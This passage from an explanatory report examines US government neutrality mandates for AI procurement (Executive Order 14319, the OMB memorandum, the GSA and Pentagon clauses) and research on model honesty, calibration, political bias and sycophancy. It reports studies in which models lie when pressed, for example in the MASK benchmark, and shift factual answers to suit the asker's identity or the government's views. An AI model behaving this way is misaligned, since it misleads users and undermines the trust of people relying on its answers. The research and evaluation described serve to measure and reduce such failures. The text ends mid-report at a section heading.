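# Effects of government neutrality mandates on AI honesty and safety training

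## What the mandates require and how developers can change a model's answers

A neutrality mandate is a government requirement, usually a condition of purchase, that an AI model's answers be free of ideological content. These mandates cover large language models (LLMs), which generate the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The United States has had such a mandate since July 2025, when President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only LLMs that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order applies only to government purchases, but the companies that sell models to agencies often sell the same models to other customers.

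Supporters see the mandate as a remedy for models whose makers put social goals ahead of accuracy. Critics expect officials who can judge a model's neutrality to favour the answers their own side likes. The mandate also matters to AI safety researchers, because developers make a model politically even-handed with the same tools they use for safety training, which teaches it to refuse or limit help with harmful requests.

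### Four places to change an answer

A developer can change a model's answers through the pre-training data, post-training, the system prompt or output filters. These methods differ considerably in cost and in how easily an outsider can see what the developer did.

In pre-training, the model processes a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and learns to predict the next word. It gets most of its information about the world at this stage, and also learns which opinions tend to go together and how people phrase them. The developer chooses which sources to include and how much weight to give each kind. These choices affect the model's answers imprecisely, because removing a class of documents shifts many associations at once. The developer learns the effect on any one answer only after a long and expensive training run.

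After pre-training, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers give it sample answers to imitate, then have people or another model compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Raters usually follow written guidelines that define "better". This stage largely determines how long the model's answers are, how much it hedges, what it refuses, and whether it answers a question about abortion with an opinion or a survey of positions. It can also introduce an unintended slant. If raters find one side's phrasing a little more reasonable, the model learns that phrasing. Fine-tuning applies similar methods to a small, chosen set of examples, and a company or its customer can do it long after the model's release.

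The system prompt is a set of standing instructions, in ordinary language, that the company places before the user's message. It might give the model a name, restrict it to certain subjects or tell it to present several views on disputed questions. The prompt doesn't change the model itself, and a company can rewrite it in an afternoon and give each customer a different one. Retrieval also adds text to the model's input. Software searches a collection of documents and places the relevant passages alongside the question, so whoever picks the collection influences the answer.

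An output filter is a program separate from the main model, often a smaller model, that reads the request or the draft answer and blocks it or substitutes a stock reply. The main model may have written a good answer that the user never sees.

Suppose a federal employee asks whether a higher minimum wage costs jobs. Pre-training determines which economists' arguments the model can draw on. Post-training determines whether it picks a side or describes the disagreement, and how confident it sounds. A system prompt could restrict it to official statistics, and a filter that classifies wage policy as too political could block the whole reply.

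Pre-training and post-training change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so they affect every customer who uses that copy. A system prompt or filter can differ between customers, so a developer can use one to satisfy a single buyer without retraining the model. Prompts and filters are also easier to disclose, because anyone can read a system prompt, but nobody can locate a political judgment by looking at the weights.

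### Executive Order 14319

The American mandate rests on Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), which Trump signed on 23 July 2025. It directs agency heads to buy only LLMs developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". The truth-seeking principle requires models to be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis", to give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The ideological neutrality principle requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless those judgments are "prompted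 by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

DEI is the only ideology the order names. Its description of DEI includes practices that almost anyone would consider faults, such as suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex, or discriminating on those grounds. But it also includes the "incorporation" into a model of ideas such as critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. A model that summarizes sociological research on hiring can hardly avoid the phrase "unconscious bias", and the order provides no test for distinguishing describing an idea from endorsing it. It defines "agency" and "LLM" but not "partisan", "ideological" or "dogma". The neutrality principle is worded broadly enough to cover a conservative slant equally, but all of the ideas named as examples belong to the American left, and officials will rely on those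 examples where definitions are missing.

The order gives three cases as evidence of the problem. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures of them. Another declined to make images celebrating the achievements of white people while doing so for other groups. A third produced text saying that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The historical pictures are clearly inaccurate. But two of the cases concern images, and the order's binding terms cover models that produce language. The order leaves each agency to decide, with guidance, whether to extend those terms to other kinds of AI.

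The rule on what developers encode makes an exception for judgments that are prompted or readily accessible. A model may therefore write a speech in favour of gun control when a user asks for one. Disclosure may also make a judgment "readily accessible". The White House instructed the drafters of the implementing guidance to let vendors meet the transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. On that reading, a company that has taught its model to use people's chosen pronouns could comply by publishing that instruction. This is uncertain because the exception does not cover the sentence before the rule, which says that models shall not manipulate responses in favour of dogmas and does not mention intent. A vendor could disclose everything and still face the complaint that its model is not neutral.

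The order also says that the federal government "should be hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models" that companies sell to private customers. This sentence is in the statement of purpose, so it states a policy but does not legally limit the government. The order puts pressure on developers through contracts, since each new federal contract for an LLM must require compliance with the principles. If an agency gives a vendor a reasonable time to fix a violation and then terminates the contract for noncompliance, the vendor pays the cost of decommissioning the model.

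### The budget office's memorandum

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, had 120 days to turn the order into instructions. OMB's director, Russell Vought, issued them three weeks late, on 11 December 2025, in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The memorandum restates both principles but omits the words "such as DEI".

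Vought's method is disclosure. An agency that solicits bids for an LLM must ask every vendor for at least four things:

- the acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the product;
- a model, system or data card, a document that summarizes the training process, the known risks and the results of evaluations;
- resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides;
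- a channel, which can be as simple as an inbox, through which users can tell the vendor about outputs that violate the principles.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their own procurement policies, and those policies must include a process for employees to report violations.

An agency can ask for enhanced disclosures when the planned use calls for more assurance, as it may with a chatbot that serves the public. The agency may ask what the developer did in pre-training and post-training that affects factual accuracy, what instructions the system prompts give for handling information that is incomplete or open to interpretation, and which kinds of output the content moderation and safety filters restrict. It may ask a reseller what it added to another developer's model. It may ask for the results of bias tests, including tests with prompt pairs, in which the evaluator makes the same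 request twice with the political side reversed (praise for one party's senator, then for the other's) and compares the answers. It may also ask about changes the developer made to comply with the regulations of any government other than the federal one, wording broad enough to include American states as well as foreign countries.

Vought advised agencies to avoid demanding model weights or other sensitive technical data where possible. He prescribed no particular test or passing score, so the purchasing agency must judge whether a given set of documents shows neutrality. He acknowledged in a footnote that the relevance of each principle will vary by use. For a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents, truth-seeking will probably be more relevant than ideological neutrality.

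The sanction depends on whether a contract term is material, meaning that a breach of it is serious enough to affect the bargain itself. Agencies should label the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment, which supports termination for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation the agency has identified. A single slanted answer does not by itself end a contract.

The requirements do not apply to national security systems, such as those for intelligence and military command, though Vought encouraged agencies to follow them there "to the extent practicable". They also do not cover AI that a contractor uses for its own administration. Agencies need only perform due diligence on free open-source models. The memorandum expires in December 2027, two years after its date, unless the director of OMB decides otherwise. The executive order has no expiry date, so agencies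 would still have to buy only compliant models after the instructions for checking compliance had expired.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) shows how much the wording can change between the White House and a contract. Under this acquisition letter, which is dated 8 May and includes a ready-made clause, a system is neutral if by default it does not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". That standard is easier to test than the order's language about dogmas, because it concerns patterns across many answers and treats all parties alike. It is also stricter in one respect, because although the letter repeats the order's exception in its definitions, the clause that binds the contractor exempts only answers to a user's explicit request for a particular perspective, not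 judgments that the developer has disclosed.

The contractor must test for bias, with prompt pairs where feasible, and verify compliance again each year. If it fails to correct a violation after written notice, the department may withhold payment, suspend particular functions, record the failure in the contractor's performance evaluation or terminate the contract. The letter excludes management and operating contracts, under which private operators run most of the national laboratories, because the policy is difficult to apply to research.

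### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs the catalogue contracts through which many agencies buy software, so its standard terms matter more than those of any single department. In 2026 it wrote three versions of clause 552.239-7001, which covers AI.

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered AI systems in general, whereas the order covers LLMs. It would have required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure compliance with the principles, and it kept the order's reference to diversity, equity and inclusion. It copied the order's ban on intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments but dropped the exception for judgments that a user requested or that were fully disclosed. The government could have run automated tests at any time for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited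 ideological content", using its own benchmarks and without having to show the contractor the benchmarks or the method. It could also have suspended use of a system until the contractor dealt with performance issues. A separate term would have barred systems from refusing requests based on a vendor's discretionary policies.

GSA published the draft on 6 March with two weeks for comment. *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026), a law-firm alert, reports that after requests from industry, GSA extended the deadline to 3 April and kept the clause out of the next update of its catalogue contracts. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), an association of contractors, raised concerns about "practicality, enforceability, and market accessibility" on topics including the Unbiased AI Principles and the government's evaluations. It warned more broadly that needless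 burdens drive companies out of the federal market and leave the government less secure.

GSA announced a second version on 17 June in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), with comments due by 3 August. Many of the changes favoured contractors. A comparison of the two drafts on Mondaq (2026), a site that carries law firms' alerts, lists a narrower scope (LLMs that process government data), protection for source code, weights and trade secrets, and a cap on decommissioning costs. A contractor would owe those costs only if it received specific written notice and then failed to remedy the problem. The government would also have to disclose enough for the contractor to understand the finding against it. The second version dropped the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion.

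The June text was stricter on neutrality itself, though. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, GSA deleted the qualifier "commercial efforts", so that contractors had to "ensure" compliance. A company can keep a promise to make an effort, but a promise that a model will be neutral is harder to keep, because a model's answers vary with the phrasing of a question and there is no agreed measure of neutrality. GSA also specified that contractors could not introduce partisan or ideological bias through training data, fine-tuning, retrieval sources, system prompts or other methods of configuration, a list that covers nearly every point at which anyone can shape an answer.

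The company that signs the contract often controls few of those points. GSA's June draft distinguished the developer that trains the model, the operator that hosts it, the integrator that sets the system prompts, retrieval sources and guardrails, and the service provider that delivers the finished product to the agency. The developer controls pre-training and most post-training. A reseller can change the prompt, but this may not change the model's answers as intended. Jenner & Block note that some AI providers have no contract with the government and may not know that their model supports a federal contract, but the contractor would still be responsible for them.

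Industry and civil-liberties groups both objected to GSA's revised AI clause in comments that summer. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists the data-analysis firm Palantir, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia among the critics. The industry's complaints included the principles and the possible exclusion of open-source models, and Palantir wanted the rule withdrawn. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) joined the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Upturn in asking GSA to remove the "ill-defined" principles, though they credited it with substantial improvements elsewhere. Because the principles lack a clear definition, contractors worried about liability for something they could not measure, while the civil-liberties groups worried about who would measure it.

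GSA issued the third version on 28 September 2026 as a deviation from its own regulations, which lets an agency apply a policy before formal rulemaking. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* quotes the new text. GSA removed the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" and almost every use of the term "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure the LLM" to answer factual questions, give priority to "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and acknowledge uncertainty. GSA therefore kept a softened form of the truth-seeking principle and dropped neutrality as a duty. It also limited decommissioning costs to 25% of the affected order. According to a second analysis on Mondaq (2026), the clause now applies only where the LLM is a "material feature" of what the government is buying.

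The government's own powers did not shrink in the same way. It still "reserves the right" to test for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. It may now suspend use of a model "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension until the contractor had addressed performance issues. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors must still supply documentation and testing methods tied to the Unbiased AI Principles on request, although the clause no longer lists the principles.

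That article takes its title from the reaction of Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University. She thinks the changes show how unworkable the requirement is, both technically and contractually, and that GSA could go only so far while the executive order stands. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, did not object to testing models for bias, but she did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means and feared it could come to mean whatever officials decide to call ideological. For example, a model asked for a history of housing in Chicago may well mention systemic racism. One reviewer will read the passage as history and another as unrequested ideology, and the executive order lends support to the second reading.

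Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Will that the slimmer clause offers less opportunity for "political weaponization" but still leaves officials some room to coerce a vendor. That seems right, and most of that room comes from the suspension power. A contractor can use documents to show that it made reasonable efforts, but it has no comparable defence against a suspension that needs no stated reason. A vendor that fears suspension therefore has reason to guess what the evaluators want. How much this matters depends on whether agencies use the power, which cannot be determined from the text.

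The clause took effect on 19 October for new GSA solicitations, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is still to come, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*.

### The Pentagon's templates

One day later, by contrast, the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, included both principles in its template contract language. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memorandum of 20 October from John Tenaglia, the department's principal director for acquisition policy, with three attachments: a form on which the office that needs the model selects the transparency requirements, standard wording for solicitations, and contract terms for the statement of work. Tenaglia called compliance with the White House directives mandatory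 but let the military departments and defense agencies tailor the wording to the risk of each purchase.

Under the templates, a contractor that receives written notice of an apparently noncompliant output has 15 business days to respond, the trade publication MeriTalk reports. The compliance terms are material, so the department has grounds to act if a vendor fails to take corrective action. The process also covers subcontractors who help provide the model. Three weeks is ample time to change a system prompt or a filter, and possibly to fine-tune the model, but far too little to redo pre-training. The deadline therefore favours quick repairs, although the vendor only has to respond within that time and the fix itself can take longer.

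A vendor that sells to several agencies now has to make a different promise to each. It promises reasonable efforts at accuracy under the GSA clause, no systematic favouritism by default to the Department of Energy, and adherence to both principles to the Pentagon, in whatever form the buying office has chosen. A company that prefers to maintain a single model may end up building it to the strictest customer's standard.

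No agency appears to have publicly suspended a model, withheld payment or ended a contract under the Unbiased AI Principles by early December 2026. This is weak evidence about what happens in private, since notices to vendors need not become public and the GSA and Pentagon terms were only weeks old. The government did order agencies that year to stop using the technology of Anthropic, the maker of Claude. But the order followed a dispute with the Pentagon over use of the model for "all lawful purposes", as Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) recounts, and had nothing to do with the neutrality of the model's answers.

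## Honesty, calibration, neutrality and sycophancy told apart

Federal contract terms now let officials test a model for bias and truthfulness. A model can pass one test and fail the other. Neither test measures whether the model is honest, whether its confidence is justified, or whether its answers change to please someone.

### Truthfulness and honesty

A model is truthful to the extent that what it says matches the facts, and honest to the extent that what it says matches what it internally represents as true. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) makes the same distinction, but *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) lists broader definitions of honesty that include accuracy, calibration and self-knowledge. The narrow definition is more useful for judging a mandate, because political pressure could change what a model says without changing the information it has stored.

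A model whose training data gave the wrong date for a treaty will repeat that date when asked, and its answer is false but honest. If a user wants the treaty to look older and the model gives an earlier date to suit them, the answer is dishonest even if the new date happens to be right.

Honesty is the harder of the two to measure, because a researcher must first find out what the model represents as true. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used 1,500 examples, each about a checkable claim, such as whether the American poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. They asked the model about each claim neutrally several times and treated a stable answer as its belief. They then gave the model a reason to state something else, for instance by having it write text for an interested party. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted the belief, and recorded an inaccuracy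 if the belief itself contradicted the facts.

Among ten widely used models, the share of examples in which the model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). These models are now old, and the rates may not hold for current ones. Even so, testing truthfulness with neutral questions alone can miss lies, because a model can know the right answer and state the wrong one under pressure.

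If a developer complied with a mandate by training a model so thoroughly on an official falsehood that it repeated the falsehood even when asked neutral questions, Ren and colleagues' procedure would record an inaccuracy but no lie. Looking inside the model might show in some cases whether it was lying. Where researchers can't get that insight, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the concept of honesty "operationally undefined".

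### Calibration and the price of false balance

A model is well calibrated when the confidence it expresses matches how often it is right. If it assigns 90% confidence to each of a hundred claims, about ninety should be true. An honest model can be badly calibrated if it overestimates the strength of its evidence. A model can also be well calibrated but useless, for example if it answers "50%" for every claim on a list where half are true.

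The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, penalizes both faults. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. If a claim is true with probability p and the model states probability q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

In the second form, p(1 − p) is uncertainty that no answer can remove, and (q − p)² is the penalty for misstating it.

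If a claim is true with probability 0.97, a model that assigns it 0.97 has an expected Brier score of 0.97 × 0.03, or about 0.029, where lower is better. A model that calls the claim an open question and assigns it 0.5 has an expected score of 0.25. This false balance worsens the score by 0.47², or about 0.22. Rounding the claim up to certainty would worsen it by only 0.03², or 0.0009, although other scoring rules penalize false certainty much more heavily.

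The same arithmetic penalizes a model that treats an open question as closed. If the evidence supports a probability of 0.6 for a claim and the model gives 0.97, the penalty is about 0.14. So a calibration test doesn't inherently favor hedging or firmness. But it requires numerical probabilities, which a phrase like "experts disagree" doesn't provide, so a tester has to ask the model for a probability or ask readers what probability they took from the answer.

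### Three senses of neutrality

People who ask for a neutral model may want it to take no side on values, to give each side equal space, or to treat requests alike when they differ only in which side they favor.

Taking no side on values can't conflict with accuracy. Whether the United States should adopt a carbon tax depends partly on facts, such as how far the tax would cut emissions, and partly on how much a person cares about prices now against the climate later. A model can report the facts and leave the weighing to the user. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a neutral answer as one that wins as much approval as possible from both sides while keeping the two levels equal. It applies this definition to questions like the carbon tax, not to factual ones such as whether climate change is occurring. In the study, 7,434 Americans rated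 AI answers on 20 disputed issues. Answers with one short paragraph for each side came closest to neutral most often, and approval on the two sides differed by less than 5% on average.

That is good evidence that people who disagree about policy can accept the same answer, but not that the answer is accurate. Participants' ratings of fairness, bias and approval were also closely correlated, so a high fairness rating may mean little more than that people liked the answer. Someone also has to decide which questions are about values, and an official who dislikes a fact can call it a matter of opinion and demand that the model take no side.

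Giving each side equal space conflicts with accuracy whenever the evidence is lopsided. If an answer about the 1969 Moon landing gave one paragraph to the view that it happened and one to the view that NASA staged it, each sentence might be true, since some people do believe it was staged. But the reader would greatly overestimate the chance that NASA staged it. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) warn of this "both-sidesism" as a cost of presenting every viewpoint.

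Neutrality can be defined as presenting significant viewpoints in proportion, without exaggerating fringe ones. Applying that definition requires judging which views are fringe, and judges can disagree even when they share a written definition. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) adapted the definition from Wikipedia's rule and had four models use it to rate encyclopedia articles on 1,394 politicians. DeepSeek's model rated 86.9% of the articles neutral, while Claude rated only 25% neutral. An agency that uses a model to grade neutrality could therefore change the result a great deal by changing the grader.

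The prompt pairs in the OMB memorandum test whether a model treats mirror-image requests alike. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a version of this test with 1,350 pairs. A grader checked whether the model gave both political sides similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence, and separately whether each answer acknowledged opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% on even-handedness but 46% on opposing views. A model can therefore answer both sides' requests equally well while often leaving out opposing views. Anthropic tested its own product and used its own model as the main grader, though it reports broadly similar results with OpenAI's GPT-5.

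A model can also easily achieve symmetry by being equally unhelpful to everyone. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* that a model that hedges on every political request will score well for balanced rhetoric, so they added a separate helpfulness score to catch this.

Applying the same effort and standard of evidence to mirror-image requests doesn't make a model less accurate, but requiring equally strong results for both does. For example, a model asked for research supporting the Moon landing and for research supporting the claim that it was a hoax should find far more for the landing. Anthropic's criterion of similar "strength of evidence" would count that difference against the model. This is a small problem for persuasive essays on disputed policy but a serious one for factual questions.

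### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is shaping an answer to please someone rather than to be accurate. A sycophantic answer can still be true. When a user says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, a model that agrees is correct, but its agreement is sycophantic if it would also have agreed with a user who said Sydney.

For this reason *SWAY* (2026) treats sycophancy as a causal question about whether the model would have answered differently if the user had supplied the same facts but taken the opposite stance. It is sensible for a model to change its answer because of new evidence, but not because the user sounds certain.

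Sycophancy can make a model less certain without making it say anything false. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) singles out cases in which a correct answer becomes an uncertain one after the user objects. If the model's stated confidence drops from 0.97 to 0.5, it incurs the same penalty of 0.22 as false balance.

Researchers disagree about whether "pleasing" is the right description of sycophancy. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) found that models also revise their answers in response to claims from outside sources, and that they defer to users even when no approval is at stake. On this account, a model has a generally useful habit of learning from its input but gives the user's word too much weight. Training the habit away could make the model worse at accepting real corrections. The account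 also suggests that a model might repeat an agency's false statement just because the agency looks like a good source.

Deference to government is sycophancy toward the government in power. It can conflict with sycophancy toward the user, as when a user from the opposition party asks about the administration's record. *BASIL* (2025) shows how to measure such influences separately by comparing a model's answers when nobody has expressed a view, when a third party holds the view, and when the user holds it. A tester could make the government the third party.

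### The swap test

A swap test applies this cause-and-effect idea to politics. The tester asks the same factual question many times and varies only who is asking or which party governs. An honest model's answers vary only randomly in wording, while a deferential model's answers shift towards whatever suits the person asking or the party in power.

For example, a tester could ask whether the national debt rose between January 2017 and January 2021, Donald Trump's first term. The correct answer is yes. Half the prompts would mention that the current president is a Republican, and half that the president is a Democrat. The model fails if it answers yes when the prompt mentions a Democrat but answers that the matter is complicated when the prompt mentions a Republican. The question needs fixed dates because the party in office can hint at the year, and the correct answer might otherwise change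 with the year. Questions about current policy are unsuitable for the same reason.

Fisher and colleagues call the property behind this test "uniform neutrality" and write it as M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), meaning that the model M gives about the same answer to question x whether the surrounding information is K or L. They also describe "reflective neutrality", in which a system mirrors each user's bias. This is sycophancy on a question of fact, though it may suit someone who wants help choosing a candidate.

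Tests have found that models' answers can shift substantially depending on who is asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six models answered 500 survey questions that divide Democrats and Republicans. With no information about the asker, their answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70–77% of the questions. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share fell to 14–43%. A progressive asker made little difference. The models may already assume a left-leaning questioner, or they may lean left by default and give way when a user objects. Because these were survey questions, a shift in the answers isn't necessarily a shift away from the truth.

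Models can also change their factual answers depending on the user's identity. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 did so on politicized questions, such as whether climate change is making extreme weather more frequent and intense. Both models were more likely to give the answer that the researchers classed as liberal when the user was Hispanic, female or non-binary than when the user was white or male. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) found that telling a model "I am a Republican" changed the order, emphasis and wording of an answer about healthcare more than its content.

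There seems to be no published test that varies the governing party named in the prompt, the version most relevant to mandates. Such a test would still miss some failures. A model that always favours Republicans would pass because it gives the same answer under every president. So would a model whose developer had trained one administration's preferences into its weights, if those preferences persist whichever party the prompt names. To catch the second failure, a tester would have to compare model versions released under different governments and rule out the many other differences between them as causes.

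### ConsistencyAI

*ConsistencyAI* (Banyas, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) may be the largest demonstration of the method on requests for facts. In November 2025, the team asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, including abortion access, border security and the trade deficit. They repeated each request with 100 invented but demographically realistic Americans as the asker. The prompt gave the person's age, sex, home town, job, education, personality and cultural background.

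Software then converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists. A score near 1 means different people received nearly the same content. The models averaged 0.8555, with xAI's Grok 4 highest at 0.9137 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lowest at 0.6719. Answers were most consistent on the trade deficit (0.9245) and least consistent on housing costs (0.8208). How politically contentious a topic was explains little of this difference, since answers about crime rates among illegal immigrants were the second most consistent.

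Because answers would vary somewhat even if the same person asked repeatedly, Banyas and colleagues had each model answer one person on one topic 100 times as a control. Twenty of the 25 models varied more between people than in the control, but only 14 did by a second measure, which compares the names of people and organizations in the answers. Banyas and colleagues conclude that the asker's profile mostly changes emphasis. When asked whether the Mexican border is secure, for instance, Qwen3 Max opened with enforcement for one group (average age 39) and with geography for another (average age 21).

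The scores need careful interpretation. The control covered only the health effects of genetically modified food, so it can't show how much of the variation on abortion or housing is random. Some variation may also be reasonable, because a person who names a home town might want facts about housing there. Empty or invalid responses contributed to at least one very low score. The figure 0.8555 is the average of the models tested, so a model that beats it is better than average but not necessarily good enough.

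Banyas and colleagues present consistency as relevant to both of the executive order's principles. But they didn't check whether the facts were true, so a model that gave all 100 people the same five falsehoods would get a perfect score. Their prompt also included neither the asker's party nor who was in government, so a high score can't rule out deference to the government.

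## The case that a mandate makes answers better calibrated and less moralizing

A person can support a neutrality mandate without trusting officials to judge ideology. The argument depends on developers' incentives and has four premises:

1. Language models lean measurably to one side of American politics.
2. Part of the lean comes from developers' choices and not from the evidence.
3. Developers correct it too little unless someone outside the company presses them.
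4. A rule that asks for accuracy and admitted uncertainty presses them in the right direction.

If all four hold, a mandate should improve calibration. A model with an unjustified lean will be too confident about claims that suit one party and hedge too much on claims that suit the other, and the Brier score penalizes both errors. A mandate should also reduce moralizing, meaning unrequested ethical comments or warnings. The executive order's example of a model that put pronouns ahead of preventing a nuclear apocalypse is largely a complaint about moralizing.

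Calibration applies only to the factual parts of a dispute. A model can assign a probability to the claim that the death penalty deters murder, but not to the claim that the state should never kill.

### How far current models lean

In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed 10,007 Americans anonymized answers from 24 models on 30 political topics and asked them to compare the answers' slant in pairs. Across 180,126 evaluations, Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favored Democratic views, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that users of both parties saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. They perceived the strongest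 slant in OpenAI's models, four times as strong as in Google's, and the second strongest in models from Elon Musk's xAI, which advertises unbiased output.

Democrats have less reason than Republicans to report a slant in Democrats' favor, so their agreement is good evidence that the lean is real, though not that the answers were false. Hall told Harrison that what users think is neutral may not match what is correct. Many of the questions also depend on values. For instance, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote that abolishing the death penalty "promotes fairness", without mentioning victims' families or deterrence.

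Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, distinguished a model's default position from the range of positions it will argue. They had 27 models write short essays on the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, a quiz with one economic and one social axis. Another model then rated whether each essay agreed with its proposition. Negative scores mean left on the economic axis and liberal on the social one. GPT-4 scored close to the center (−0.6 and −0.5), while the much later GPT-5-mini scored −6.2 and −6.3.

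They then told each model to adopt extreme political personas and measured how much of the quiz's map its essays covered. The share rose from 45% for GPT-4 to 62.5% for GPT-5-mini, and from under 2% for Meta's Llama 2 to about 51% for Llama 4. A newer model may therefore lean further left by default and still argue a wider range of positions on request. The quiz is crude, since a score of zero needn't match the center of any real electorate. But the difference between default and range matters for mandates, because prompt pairs that request arguments for each side mostly test the range, while a user who simply asks a question gets the default.

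The most widely discussed recent test appeared in the *Washington Post*. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) put the questions from Westwood's study to six models. He limited answers to 30 words and sorted them by hand according to whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. GPT-5.5, the model behind ChatGPT, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. It endorsed single-payer health care and the abolition of the electoral college.

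The other models varied widely. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments 70% of the time, compared with 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for xAI's Grok 4.3 and 7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Arya, a model that the right-wing social network Gab advertises as built on conservative principles, still did so half the time.

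OpenAI told Schaul that it couldn't replicate his findings, and Anthropic objected that the test doesn't reflect how most people use its products. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, supports Anthropic's objection. It describes a replication that removed Schaul's constraints one after another. The table gives the share of answers that contained only left-leaning arguments.

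| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Schaul's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt, no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

A question counted as fringe if fewer than 30% of Democrats favored the left-leaning answer or fewer than 30% of Republicans favored the right-leaning one. One asked whether the United States should conquer new territories for their resources. Few Republicans think it should, so a model's answering no doesn't indicate a Democratic lean. It was reasonable to exclude such questions from a test of partisanship.

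But counting one-sided answers is a lenient test, because a model could describe both positions every time, recommend the Democratic one, and still get a perfect score. When the same post's author had two newer models rescore the answers more strictly, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left, and 67.4% were at least somewhat left of center overall, though only 10.5% took solidly left positions. For Claude Opus 4.8, 29.5% showed some preference for the left and 81.1% were even-handed overall. The rescored figures appear to rest on only 95 answers from each model.

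Models can also misjudge slant. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often label neutral news articles as left-leaning. The same error in grading could inflate the result. The replication's main grader agreed with Schaul's own labels in 178 of 180 cases, but those labels used his simpler categories.

There is therefore good evidence that GPT-5.5 leans moderately left by default and that Claude leans slightly left. The 80% figure mostly reflects the test's conditions. Even the instruction not to give "the essay" a title may have pushed the models towards arguing for one side, as essays often do, although that effect was within the margin of error. An agency that tests models with its own prompts could just as easily change a vendor's score accidentally.

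### How much of the lean developers choose

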